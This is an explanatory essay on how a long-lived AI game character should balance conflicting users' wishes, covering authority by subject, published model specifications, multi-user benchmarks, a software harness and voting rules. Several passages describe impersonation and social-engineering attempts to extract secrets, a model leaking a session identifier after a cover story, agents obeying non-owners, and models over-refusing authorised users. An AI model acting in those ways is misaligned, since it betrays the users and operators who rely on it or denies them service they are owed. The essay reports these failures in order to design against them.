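# How a long-lived AI character should act among many users with conflicting wishes

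## What a persistent AI character is and why its users' wishes conflict

A persistent AI character has a stable name and personality, meets many people over many sessions and keeps some memory of them. It may be a shopkeeper in an online role-playing game, a resident of a chat server or a companion on a social platform. Its operator, the company or person who runs it, writes its standing instructions (often called the system prompt), which the underlying AI model receives before anyone speaks to it. A user is anyone who talks to the character or plays alongside it. Unlike an assistant that answers one person in private, a character in a shared world often has to weigh one user's wishes against another's, because the people around it want different things and it will probably meet all of them again.

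### From scripts to language models

Most characters in commercial games follow scripts. A designer writes the lines in advance and sets conditions for them, so a guard says one thing to a player who carries the king's letter and another to a player who does not. For movement and combat, designers often use a behaviour tree, a branching set of checks that the game runs many times a second to pick the next action. Because a scripted character does only what its designers specified, players tire of it quickly, but testers can check every branch before release. When two players want incompatible things from a scripted shopkeeper, the designer has already decided what happens, perhaps by giving each player a separate conversation or by serving whoever clicked first.

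A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, replaces the fixed list of lines. Players can say anything, and the model writes a reply that nobody has read in advance. The designer writes instructions for how the character should speak, and the model responds even to quarrels the designer did not foresee.

Imagine an AI innkeeper that a small game studio operates in a shared online world. A volunteer moderator, whom the studio has authorised to enforce the community's rules, visits most evenings. Three friends, Ana, Ben and Chidi, belong to the same guild (a standing team of players) and meet at the inn. Dana visits as often as they do but is not in the guild. Emeka joined the game this week and knows nobody.

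The language model is only one part of this innkeeper. The standing instructions describe a gruff host, list what the inn sells and forbid any hint about next month's storyline. The current conversation supplies recent lines from the common room, up to the limit of what the model can take in at once. A memory store holds notes from earlier visits, and software picks a few of them to add to the model's input. Some notes are private memory, usable only with the person they came from, and others are shared memory, usable with everyone. The innkeeper can also take actions, which are renting out a room, holding a parcel, passing on a message, whispering to one player and calling the moderator.

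On every turn, the studio's software combines the instructions, the conversation and the chosen notes into one text and sends it to the model. The model replies with speech and sometimes a request for an action, which the game carries out or blocks. The operator can therefore enforce a rule in the game's software or only state it in the instructions. If the software refuses to release a parcel to anyone except the named recipient, that rule holds whatever the model writes, whereas a rule that is only in the instructions holds as far as the model follows it.

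PUBG Ally, a voice-driven AI teammate that the South Korean company Krafton built for its shooting game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, has the same parts. Two of its developers described the design in an interview with NVIDIA, the chipmaker whose software Ally uses. Speech recognition turns the player's words into text, and a small language model on the player's own computer interprets them. The model looks up the state of the match through tools that return plain sentences about Ally's health, its ammunition, its teammate or nearby items. Under its system prompt, it must treat those results as the only truth about the current match. A language model is too slow for aiming and moving, so a scripted behaviour tree handles them. Any operator whose character needs fast reflexes will probably end up with a similar mixture.

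Ally's long-term memory holds a profile of the player (name, preferred weapons, favourite landing spots, personal details the player has shared) and a record of their earlier matches together. Krafton also told players that Ally does not learn by itself in real time, according to Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*. Both statements can be true because the saved notes change between matches while the model stays the same. A character of this kind "remembers" someone only when software includes the relevant note in the model's input.

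### One "user" for a whole room

Most chat interfaces for language models sort text by role. One role is for standing instructions, another is for the model's earlier replies, and a role called "user" is for what people type. This scheme suits a product in which one person types into one window, but it has no separate roles for several users, such as Ana, Ben and Chidi.

Developers usually work around this by putting a name in front of each line, so the model receives Ana's and Ben's remarks in a single block of "user" text. The model then has to infer who is speaking, whether the remark is meant for the innkeeper at all, and whose request "the same again" refers to. Some interfaces accept an optional name with each message, which helps with attribution but gives the named person no particular standing. Because a name inside a message is only text, Ben can type a new line that starts with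 the moderator's name and a colon, and the model may be unable to distinguish it from a real order by the moderator unless the studio's software marks the difference.

The format can also hide a disagreement. If Ana asks for a story and Ben then asks for silence, the two consecutive "user" requests look much like one person changing their mind. Following the latest instruction is sensible in a private chat, but in a shared room it lets whoever spoke last decide for everyone.

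### Julia, and the long gap after it

Characters that live among many people existed before language models. Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University wrote Julia for TinyMUDs, text-only worlds in which players walked from room to room and talked by typing. *What's An Agent, Anyway?* (Foner, 1993) used Julia as a case study of what counts as an agent. The program logged in over the network as a human player would. It had little grasp of language. It looked for strings of characters in a given order, such as "are", "you" and "robot", and chose more or less at random from a few stock replies. When a question began with "who many pennies" instead of "how many pennies", Julia reported which players were asleep.

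Julia nevertheless had much of what a persistent character needs. It mapped the world and gave directions. It carried messages for people who were offline, and once reported holding 144 of them for 98 players. It mostly stayed out of conversations unless somebody named it, addressed it directly or had just been talking to it. Foner thought that robots without such manners were soon discarded. When a player whispered to Julia, it whispered back. It ignored anyone who attacked it for days afterwards, though paying it about a hundred pennies of game money usually ended the silence.

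Some of these abilities served one player at another's expense. Anyone could ask Julia where it had last seen a player and what that player had once said. In one of Foner's transcripts, it also gives out an absent player's email address. On request, Julia would sing a song warning people to be careful because it was always watching. Foner thought this joke had a serious purpose, because it let players know that Julia might quote them against their wishes. But the song was weak protection, since people heard it only if they knew to ask for it.

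A few later programs went further, among them Cobot, which learned from the rewards and punishments that the inhabitants of another text world gave it. Most chatbots, however, were designed to talk with one person at a time. *Beyond Dyadic Interactions* (Seering, Luria and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 104 research papers on chatbots and found that 91 treated the chatbot as a partner for one person. Six dealt with bots that broadcast to an audience, six with bots that took part in a conversation among several people, and one fitted no category. The researchers also collected 130 chatbots from outside academia and classed 103 as one-to-one, 14 as broadcasters and 13 as group participants. They warned against reading much into these proportions, because they had been gathering examples of every type they could find.

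Seering and colleagues found that the few group chatbots in the research papers were all tools for supporting a community, and that none was designed to be a member of one. They named turn-taking as a serious technical barrier. People judge when to speak in a group from status, posture and tone of voice, but a text program has little of this information. Julia avoids the problem by waiting to be addressed, and so never joins a conversation uninvited.

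Language models have since removed much of the obstacle. They can follow loosely worded conversation among several speakers, even when it contains typos. Characters can hold spoken conversations and carry notes from one session to the next. Ally also speaks unprompted, because events in the match can trigger its model, just as the player's voice can.

In the mode that Krafton released, Ally teams up with a single human player, so the question of whose orders it should follow hardly comes up. Even so, Krafton had trouble predicting what players would like. Inven Global reported that, to gather training data, the company rented whole internet cafés and had more than 1,000 people play about 40,000 matches with versions in development. The team had devised its own score for a good teammate from measures of dialogue and action, but the testers' rankings differed sharply from what the score predicted,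 and predicting what will please five users in a room will probably be harder.

Ally is not currently on general release. Its public beta ran from 17 June to 1 July 2026. On 29 July, Krafton's chief executive, Kim Chang-han, told investors that an upgraded version was in development, according to Inven Global's *KRAFTON Reports 73% Revenue Growth in First Half* (2026). AI and Games Conference's *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026) listed a Krafton talk for 10 November on lessons from the live deployment. Krafton held another earnings call on the same day, and 곽's (2026) report on it for the Korean outlet iNews24 covers the company's forthcoming games and language models but gives no date for Ally's return.

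During playtests, a player asked Ally to look out for a Beryl, a type of rifle, and in later matches Ally found one without a reminder. This is good service when the team has only one human. If a second human also wants the rifle, even this small request creates a conflict, because acting on the first player's saved preference means denying the rifle to the second.

### Four conflicts at the inn

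The operator and a user may disagree. The studio wants next month's storyline kept secret, and Ana asks about it every night. Julia worked under similar rules: it refused money to players who were too new, and it charged a penny for each quotation so that nobody could empty the collection at once. Those rules inconvenienced individuals but kept a shared resource going. An operator can also write rules that serve only itself. For example, the innkeeper's standing instructions might be to keep guests talking as long as possible, when Chidi has said that he must log off by ten. The studio's interest in revenue then conflicts with Chidi's need to leave. Such commercial pressure is foreseeable, since companies have to pay for these characters somehow; Kim told investors that Krafton was still studying whether Ally could make money.

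Users who are present together compete for the innkeeper's attention and for use of the room. Ana wants a ghost story while Ben wants quiet to plan a raid. Whispering would settle some disputes, because the innkeeper can give Dana directions without disturbing anyone, but it can't settle this one, because Ben will hear any story told aloud in the common room. It also doesn't help when Dana and Emeka both want the last free bed. Julia had a similar problem whenever two players wanted it in different places. In one transcript, it excuses itself and leaves the people it was with because somebody is paging from another room.

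Users' wishes can also conflict when one of them is offline. Chidi leaves a parcel with the innkeeper for Dana and logs off. An hour later Ben asks for it and says Chidi won't mind. Ben can keep pressing his case, but Chidi's wishes are recorded only in one note in the memory store. If the software failed to save that note, or does not retrieve it, the model has only a friendly request from a regular and no reason to refuse. Users who are present therefore have an advantage over those who are absent. The innkeeper still shouldn't treat every stored wish as binding, because Chidi may have changed his mind since, and a note from March is poor evidence of what he wants in June.

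A user's wish can also conflict with the interests of a bystander, someone affected by what the character does who has given it no instruction. Ben asks the innkeeper to greet Emeka with a rude nickname whenever he walks in. Emeka has never spoken to the innkeeper, so he has made no request that it could weigh against Ben's. Several of the bots that Seering and colleagues sketched as design ideas would have put people in this position. One would rank members of a group in yearbook style to show newcomers who was who. Another would post comic obituaries for users whom the moderators had banned, to keep examples of unacceptable behaviour in view. But the person in the ranking or the obituary did not ask for it, and may be the only one who doesn't find it funny.

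Bystanders can be people outside the game. If Dana tells the innkeeper about her sister's illness and Ana later asks why Dana seemed upset, the sister has a stake in the answer, even though she has never heard of the inn. Emeka can more easily go from bystander to user. He becomes a user the first time he asks the innkeeper for a room, and the innkeeper then has to weigh his wishes alongside Ben's.

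## Deciding who may instruct the character and on what

Once Emeka asks for a room, the innkeeper has to weigh his wishes but doesn't have to obey him about everything. Emeka can decide whether to rent a bed, but not who sleeps in the next one. The studio should set these limits before the character meets anyone. Otherwise the language model has to work them out while players are arguing, from what those players tell it.

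A principal is a person or body whose instructions the character should act on, within limits. At the inn, nearly everyone is a principal on some subjects, but no one is a principal on all of them.

### Listing the claims

The studio can start by listing everyone who might instruct the innkeeper or be affected by what it does. The list includes the studio itself, the volunteer moderator, the five players and the company that supplies the language model, since its terms bind the studio. Absent people are easier to forget, but Chidi still has a claim after he logs off, and so does Dana's sister, who has never played. The guild is a harder case because when Ben tells the innkeeper that "the guild wants" something, he speaks only for himself unless the guild has appointed him.

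Next to each name, the studio records the basis for that person's claim. An owner can decide what happens to their property, so Chidi can redirect his parcel or take it back until Dana collects it. A role gives authority only for that job, so the moderator can silence a player who breaks the community's rules but can't order free drinks for friends. People can consent to what others do to them, and they can limit or withdraw that consent. Emeka might enjoy a rude nickname from Ben but object to the same one from the innkeeper. Someone who is only affected, like Dana's sister, usually can't give orders, but her interests can still rule out something a user has asked for.

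Regular attendance is not on this list. Ana has come to the inn every night for months. That may earn her a warmer greeting, but it gives her no authority over Emeka's room.

### Authority by subject

Assigning authority by subject works better than ranking everyone once, because it ties each person's power to the reason for having it. A single ranking, with the studio at the top, then the moderator, then the players, is easy to write and settles any dispute between people of different rank, but it settles many of them badly. A moderator who outranks Dana on everything can open her parcel, and Ben can choose Emeka's nickname if Emeka ranks last because he is new.

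| Subject | Who decides | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Next month's storyline | The studio | Ask, and hear that the innkeeper won't discuss it |
| Enforcing the community's rules | The moderator on duty | Report a problem or appeal to the studio |
| A parcel left at the inn | The sender, until the recipient collects it | Leave a message for the sender |
| What the innkeeper calls a player | That player, within the community's rules | Suggest a name |
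| Private memory | The person it came from | Ask that person directly |
| A guest's own booking | The guest, at the studio's prices | Ask for another bed |
| Stories and noise in the common room | The players present, as equals | Ask the moderator to act if someone breaks a rule |

The innkeeper should not give Ben the parcel, because Chidi sent it and so decides who receives it, and he has named Dana. Ben's assurance that Chidi won't mind is at most a reason to ask Chidi. The innkeeper can offer to pass on Ben's message, and if Chidi agrees, he can change the recipient through the game's own menu.

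Subjects can overlap, however. If Dana reports an abusive letter inside the parcel, the matter concerns both property and the community's rules. The studio needs a further rule for such cases, and a sensible one is that an action that falls under two subjects needs permission under both. The moderator could then have the innkeeper hold the parcel, but could not give it to somebody else. If the table leaves out a subject, the innkeeper should choose whatever is easiest to undo and ask the studio.

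This takes more work than a ranking, and the last row doesn't resolve the conflict between Ana, who wants a story, and Ben, who wants quiet. A ranking wouldn't either, since neither outranks the other.

Some limits should bind everyone, including the studio. The innkeeper should not repeat private memory without the consent of the person it came from, deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, obstruct a guest who wants to leave, or help anyone injure a person outside the game. The list should stay short, because every fixed limit takes a decision away from someone who might have a good reason to choose differently.

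### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

The studio can build on the rules that model companies publish about whom their models should obey. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, gives each instruction a level of authority. "Root" rules come from the Model Spec itself, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Below them, in descending order, are OpenAI's "system" instructions, instructions from the "developer" who builds a product on the model, instructions from the "user", and "guidelines" that context can override. For instance, a request to talk like a pirate is enough to set aside the guideline against swearing.

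In this scheme, the innkeeper's studio is a developer and all the players are users. The volunteer moderator is also a user, unless the studio describes the moderator's powers in its own instructions. The application attaches the role to each message, so Ben can't become a developer by typing that he is one. The ordering has no ranks within the user level, so it does not put the moderator above Ben.

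Under the Model Spec, when two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. In the common room, whoever spoke last would again decide between Ana's story and Ben's silence. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a revision of 18 August 2026 that covers teenagers, unsupported premises and the limits of a model's abilities, but mention no change to this part.

The default rules protect absent users less well. A note from the memory store will usually reach the model as quoted text or the result of a software tool, and neither has any authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it. OpenAI has a good reason for this rule, since a web page might contain a malicious command. But if Chidi's wishes about the parcel are to count when Ben argues against them, the studio should state in its own instructions that the innkeeper must honour recorded deliveries. OpenAI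 clarified in October 2025 that a model may sometimes treat a relevant tool result as having implicit authority if this fits what the user intends. With several users, it is unclear whose intention counts.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, also sets out who may instruct the company's Claude models, but relies more on judgement. The accompanying announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and end users. Operators can shape and restrict what Claude does within Anthropic's limits, and can give users permissions up to the level of their own. Users keep the right to make decisions about their own lives.

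The constitution's provisions for several people using Claude at once are closer to the innkeeper's table. An operator can tell Claude how to prioritise different users, and one user can have authority over a project's design while another controls its resources. The operator still has to decide how to allocate that authority. A studio would also have to decide whether a parcel belongs to its sender or its recipient, since neither company's scheme settles that.

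Both companies treat third parties mainly as people to protect. OpenAI wants its models to avoid serious harm to "users or others" and to safeguard individuals' privacy. Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to the interests of people in a conversation who are not its principals, while treating their instructions as information. Emeka is owed this kind of protection under either document, even before he speaks to the innkeeper. It should be enough to spare him the nickname, although both documents leave much to the model's judgment of how much the joke would hurt.

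OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) suggests one reason for a studio to keep the table rather than ask a capable model to do whatever is best for everyone. Benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, but it wants its models to follow applicable instructions in order of authority rather than pursue that goal autonomously. The same reasoning applies in a single inn. If the innkeeper decided for itself that Dana needed the parcel's contents less than Ben did, Chidi could no longer rely on it to deliver anything.

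### The same problem as a formula

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, wrote the task of serving several principals as an optimisation problem:

max over *a* ∈ *A* of Σᵢ *wᵢ* *Uᵢ*(*a*; *Cᵢ*, *pᵢ*), subject to *a* ∈ *F*(*C*ₛₕₐᵣₑ, Π)

Here *a* is one action, such as a reply, a use of a tool or a decision to disclose something, and *A* is the set of all actions the character could take. The letter *i* numbers the users from 1 to *N*. *Uᵢ* is user *i*'s utility, a number for how well the action serves that person, including how well it protects their privacy. It depends on *Cᵢ*, the user's private context (what only they have told the character), and on *pᵢ*, their authority. The weight *wᵢ*, which is zero or more, sets how much the user's utility counts. The character adds up the weighted utilities of all the users (Σ) and picks the action with the highest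 total (max).

The second half restricts the choice to *F*, the set of permitted actions. *F* is determined by the explicit policy, Π, together with *C*ₛₕₐᵣₑ, the information that the policy lets the character use in common. The policy's precedence rules forbid the character from granting a request if that means failing a conflicting request with more authority behind it. Its access control rules determine who may see or change a piece of information.

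The parcel example shows why the restriction matters. Suppose all weights equal 1. Handing the parcel to Ben raises his utility by 5 and Ana's by 2, because her guild can use the contents, and lowers Chidi's and Dana's by 3 each. The total is 5 + 2 − 3 − 3 = 1. Keeping the parcel affects nobody and scores 0, so a character that only added up utilities would give it to Ben. If only the named recipient may collect a parcel, handing it to Ben is no longer in *F*, so its score doesn't matter.

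The formula is less helpful with the common room because someone has to supply the weights, and adding Ana's enjoyment to Ben's makes sense only if both can be measured on the same scale. Yang and colleagues tested three cases in which written rules already determined the right answer, and left the weighing of people's differing preferences to future work.

### How well models follow such rules

They tested 26 models on their benchmark, Muses-Bench, a standard set of tasks that all take place in an imaginary office. In the first scenario, between two and ten people give instructions, and the model must decide which to accept and then carry them out. For example, a chief executive might order a halt to a project while an engineer asks to continue it. In the second, the model guards a secret, such as a salary record, and has a list of people who may see it. Others try to get it by falsely claiming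 authorisation, pleading urgency or acting out a role. In the third, the model arranges a meeting among people who may reveal their availability only when it asks.

Nearly all the models followed instructions less accurately when the instructions conflicted. Accuracy here is the share of checkable requirements, such as a word limit, that a model's answer met. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% with compatible instructions to 62% with conflicting ones. Newer models declined less. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, fell from 94.2% to 91.2%.

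Having to choose between people accounts for only part of this loss. Yang and colleagues reran the conflict cases on four models, keeping only the highest-ranking person's request. Qwen3-30B gained 11 percentage points and GPT-4o-mini about 6, as one would expect if the rival requests had been causing errors. GPT-5.2's score hardly changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell 7 points. For these two, the conflict cases were probably harder for some other reason, perhaps the particular requirements they contained.

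The researchers also tested cases where job titles didn't match authority. An intern might have the highest authority on a task, and the prompt stated that authority followed ownership of the task. Three of the four models followed the stated authority about as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower, which suggests that it partly relied on its own assumptions about who is senior. A game studio that lets players call themselves "Lord Commander" should check that its innkeeper doesn't defer to them because of the title.

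The models leaked more secrets as conversations went on. The privacy score, which is the share of unauthorised people to whom the model revealed nothing, fell from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% by the tenth for Claude Sonnet 5. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much older model, it fell from 97% to 82% by the fifth round. Most of the decline generally came in the first six rounds. In one transcript, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an unauthorised user access to a vault and then, after a cover story, disclosed the session identifier while still insisting that access to the vault was forbidden. A persistent character has far more than ten rounds with its regulars. The benchmark did not test months of acquaintance, so the decline over a single conversation can't reliably predict what would happen at the inn, but an operator should not treat one correct refusal as strong evidence that the character will keep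 a secret.

A model can also protect secrets by refusing nearly everyone. To detect this, Yang and colleagues measured utility too, here meaning the share of authorised people who received what they were entitled to.

| Model | Privacy (%) | Utility (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

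An innkeeper with GPT-5.6 Sol's record would almost never give a parcel to the wrong person, but about two times in five it would fail to give Dana her own. Declining a request that the character should have carried out is called over-refusal. It is less dramatic than giving a parcel to the wrong person, but players who run into it every evening will stop using the inn. GLM-5.3 scored close to the best on both privacy and usefulness, which suggests that improving one doesn't always require sacrificing the other.

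The presence of other people changed these results, and the effect on privacy differed between models. GPT-5.2 served 60% of authorised users when others took part in the conversation and more than 99% when it dealt with them alone. It kept every secret in a group but leaked in 32% of cases when alone with the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy, by contrast, eroded three times as much in a group. A studio that tests its innkeeper only in private conversations could therefore badly misjudge how it will behave in the common room, and couldn't predict the direction of the error without testing it there.

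Arranging meetings was the hardest scenario. Even GLM-5.3, which did best, failed in about a fifth of cases. Success fell as groups grew from 2 to 20 people. Llama 3 70B once announced a consensus on Wednesday at 10:30 although a required participant had just said that he could not come. When a single organiser answered for everyone from their calendars, with the same constraints, success rates were 15 to 32 points higher for the four models tested this way. The main difficulty therefore seems to be keeping track of who wants what.

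A language model played the people in these tests, and using a weaker model for this lowered meeting success by 3 to 28 points. Human raters found a sample of the cases plausible. But office workers who want a salary figure differ from players who want a parcel, so the kinds of failure matter more to a game studio than the exact percentages.

A studio should not copy the benchmark's instruction-following scenario in ranking everyone on one authority scale, from executives down to interns. Yang and colleagues call this scale "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation". They argue that in real use, authority should come from an explicit, auditable policy based on ownership, delegation and consent, and that users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions. They warn that encoding seniority alone could reinforce an organisation's existing inequalities of power.

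### Checking authority outside the model

Pasting the studio's table into the standing instructions may not be enough to make the model follow it. In a similar test, Yang and colleagues gave four models a verified list of who held what authority and a written procedure for resolving conflicts. Qwen3-30B improved by 7 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 6 points worse, and the changes in the other two were small enough to be chance. In the Agents of Chaos trial, AI agents obeyed people who were not their owners. Players who would gain from an exception can also keep trying until the model grants one.

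Software does not have this weakness. The game's database records the named recipient of a parcel, so a few lines of code can check whether it is Ben without reading anything he has typed. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) built a general version of this idea in *Harness-MU*. A harness is the ordinary software around a model that controls what goes into it and what happens to its output.

Harness-MU keeps a profile for each user with three parts: an authority level, the user's instructions (divided into firm requirements and softer wishes), and private context. Before the model writes anything, a component called the Gatekeeper works out from the declared policy what each person may see. A Mediator then plans how to treat each request, and for this it uses weights:

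*wₖ* = φ(*αₖ*) / Σⱼ φ(*αⱼ*)

In this expression, *αₖ* is the authority level of user *k*, and φ is an increasing function that turns levels into positive numbers. Dividing by the sum over all users *j* makes the weights add up to 1. If three users have levels 10, 4 and 4 and φ leaves the levels as they are, the weights are about 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22. If φ squares the levels, the weights are about 0.76, 0.12 and 0.12. The weights therefore depend heavily on φ, which someone at the studio has to choose.

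Each user then gets a separate call to the model, called a Worker, whose input contains that user's conversation and nobody else's. Ben cannot insert an order into Dana's conversation, because none of his text enters it. Finally, a ComplianceChecker, which is ordinary code, searches every reply for protected words and replaces any reply that would reveal them to the wrong person.

Fan and colleagues tested Harness-MU with four models on two of the Muses-Bench scenarios, leaving out the meetings. With it, all four models had perfect privacy scores. Utility rose from 60% to 99% for DeepSeek's model, from 72% to 99% for Qwen's, from 70% to 99% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 26% to 59% for OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano. On conflicting instructions, GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy rose from 31% to 78%, and DeepSeek's from 87% to 97%.

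The perfect privacy scores were more or less guaranteed, because the checker blocks any reply that contains a protected string of characters and the test counts a leak when a reply contains such a string. String matching can catch a password, which is the same every time, but Dana's news about her sister can be worded in many ways. The innkeeper could give it away with "she's had a worrying call from home", which a search for the sister's name would miss. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that word-level matching can fail against disguised leaks, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the permission boundaries as "unbreakable".

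The separate conversations did surprisingly little for privacy. Before the checker ran, DeepSeek's replies scored 93.2%, against 92.6% without Harness-MU at all, and Gemini's score also barely changed. A model can only leak a secret it has been given, so the Workers apparently still had the protected material in their input when they answered people who had no right to it. For the innkeeper, the better design is to leave Dana's note out of the model's input whenever Ben asks, and to keep the checker as a backup.

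The usefulness gains are more convincing. With compatible instructions, GPT-4.1 nano gained 49 points in instruction-following, and only about 8 of them came from the checker, which runs the same tests that produce the final score and sends failed answers back for revision. Most of the improvement was already in the first drafts, once the model had one person to answer and a clear plan for doing so.

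All this took about five times as many tokens (the word fragments by which companies charge for model use), a cost that a small studio would notice, though it was slightly quicker because the Workers ran at the same time. The studio would also have to adapt the design, since a separate conversation for each player suits whispers but not remarks that the whole common room hears. Before the innkeeper speaks aloud, the software has to check that everyone present may hear the information the innkeeper is about to use. And because Harness-MU gives each user one authority level for everything, the studio would need to store a separate level for each subject to keep the software from reintroducing a single ranking.

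### The operator's power and the right to appeal

One objection to building the rules into software is that the studio writes the table, so its interests will tend to come first, and code enforces a bad rule as reliably as a good one. If the standing instructions tell the innkeeper to keep Chidi talking past ten, a model that weighs his interests might still let him go, but a software check would enforce the instruction. A similar objection applies to the model companies. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany credits Anthropic for its transparency and observes that the constitution includes considerations the company might be uncomfortable discussing in public, such as the general precedence of its own interests over those of users and operators.

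OpenAI's Model Spec gives developers broad latitude on the expectation that those who restrict their users too much will do worse in an open market. This is plausible for a customer-service chatbot but less so for a persistent character, because Dana cannot take her friends, her reputation and a year of the innkeeper's memories to a rival game. The longer a character has known its users, the more its operator can restrict them without losing them.

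Even if the studio left enforcement to the model, it would keep its power, because it would still write the instructions, choose the model and control the memory store. The change would also add a second source of unfairness by rewarding the players who are best at persuading a model. Emeka, who is new and knows nobody, is unlikely to be one of them. The objection is really about who writes the table and whether anyone can challenge it, and those questions arise however the studio enforces its rules.

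The reply Yang and colleagues suggest is to let users contest decisions, and it can be quite concrete. The studio publishes the table. When the innkeeper refuses something, it tells the player which rule applied, as far as it can without exposing someone else's secret. The software records the decision, and a player who disagrees can appeal to a person who did not make it. For example, if the moderator bars Emeka from the common room, a studio staff member reviews the record and can let him back in. Software helps here because a logged rule is much easier to review than a model's impression of who seemed trustworthy.

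Appeals have weaknesses. The studio judges complaints about its own rules, so the fixed limits have to bind the studio too, and players need to be able to see them. A small company also has little staff time for appeals, and nobody can appeal in time to stop a ghost story that the innkeeper is already telling. If the innkeeper can't undo an action, the appeal has to be settled before it acts. For example, if Ben disputes who should get the parcel, the software should hold it until Chidi or a member of staff has answered.

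## Choosing between users who have equal standing

Ana wants a ghost story and Ben wants quiet. Players have equal standing in the common room, so the innkeeper can't use the studio's table of authority to decide between them. Often, though, the innkeeper can avoid having to choose one player's wish over the other's.

### Avoiding a forced choice

The simplest solution is to serve people separately. The innkeeper rents out rooms, so Ana and anyone who wants to join her can hear the story upstairs while Ben plans his raid below. A studio can make this easier by adding a button that mutes the storyteller for one player. But serving people separately doesn't help when Ana wants the whole inn as her audience.

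Taking turns works when both wishes can wait. If Ben's raid starts at nine, the story can start at nine too. The innkeeper should check who has to leave first, because Chidi logs off at ten and would get only fifteen minutes of a story that began at 9:45.

Asking the reason for a request can also help. Ben may want quiet only because the story pushes his guild's messages off the screen, in which case a separate chat tab would satisfy him. But players will tire of an innkeeper that questions them about everything, so it should ask only when the answer could change what it does.

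Failing that, the innkeeper can describe the options and let the group decide. Language models seldom do this unprompted. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three recent models the ratings that pairs of users had assigned to five options. In the main cases, the option with the highest combined rating was not the best one for the less satisfied user. Without further instructions, the models recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of these cases and did not ask how to make the trade-off. When the user said that the model should not settle the trade-off, the models settled it in only one of 3,600 responses. In the other responses, they nearly always showed which option each approach led to and asked the user to choose.

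Even with the instruction, when both users had the same favourite, GPT-5.6 Sol still recommended it every time, Claude Sonnet 5 in 98.5% of cases and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 83%. One line in the standing instructions would therefore probably be enough to make the innkeeper ask, although Du tested single requests with numerical ratings, not a noisy conversation among five people.

A group can argue until closing time, and a newcomer like Emeka may not speak up. The innkeeper should set a time limit, take answers by whisper, and announce beforehand the rule it will apply if the players can't agree.

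### One evening, four rules

Suppose the inn can host one event tonight, and the innkeeper asks each player to score three possibilities from 1 to 10.

| | Duel | Song contest | Quiet evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Ben | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Chidi | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Dana | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Emeka | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| First choices | **3** | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 32 | **34** | 22 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 3 | **4** |
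| Product | 1,000 | **10,584** | 1,600 |

If each user votes for their first choice, the duel wins with three votes out of five. The vote doesn't measure how much anyone cares, so it makes no difference that Dana and Emeka would hate the duel. The three guild friends will win every vote of this kind as long as they agree.

The song contest has the highest total. If the innkeeper chooses it over the duel, the three friends lose 8 points between them, and Dana and Emeka gain 10. If the innkeeper instead aims only to make the worst-off player's score as high as possible, it will hold a quiet evening. This raises the lowest score from 3 to 4 but lowers the group's total by 12.

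The last rule multiplies the scores, and the song contest wins again. The product depends on proportional changes, so raising Emeka's score from 1 to 3 triples it, while raising Ana's from 7 to 10 adds only 43%. Economists call this product Nash welfare. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) uses it alongside the total because it prevents one player from getting nothing. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but the product favours the response that everybody moderately likes.

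These results depend on what the scores mean. Emeka never goes above 5, perhaps because he scores cautiously. If he doubled all his scores to use the full scale, the lowest score for the song contest would be 6, and the worst-off rule would choose it over the quiet evening. Doubling one person's scores can't change the winner under the product rule, because it doubles every option's product. It can't change a vote either, because a vote uses only each person's favourite. The total and the worst-off rule both require Emeka's 5 to mean the same as Ana's 5, and the innkeeper can't check that.

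It can't check whether the scores are honest either. If Ana reports 1 instead of 7 for the song contest, its total falls from 34 to 28 and the duel wins with 32. Ana gets the event she values at 10, and Dana gets one she values at 1 instead of 9. Under the product rule, the same lie lowers the song contest's score to 1,512, so the quiet evening wins with 1,600 and Ana gets her least favourite event. Under the worst-off rule, Ana can make the song contest win by reporting 2 instead of 4 for the quiet evening.

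### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The best-known argument for adding people's scores comes from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955), which proves from two premises that overall value must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The first premise is that each person's evaluations, and the overall moral evaluation, follow expected utility theory, under which a gamble is worth the probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes. The second is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone.

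*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof with pieces of fruit, but rooms at the inn work equally well. In one gamble on a fair coin, heads gives both Ana and Ben a room and tails gives neither of them one. In another, heads gives a room only to Ana and tails gives one only to Ben. Each of them has a 50% chance of a room either way, so by the second premise the gambles are equally good. If the outcome in which nobody gets a room counts as zero, then half the value of "both" equals half the value of "only Ana" plus half the value of "only Ben". Doubling both sides shows that the value of "both" is the sum of the other two values.

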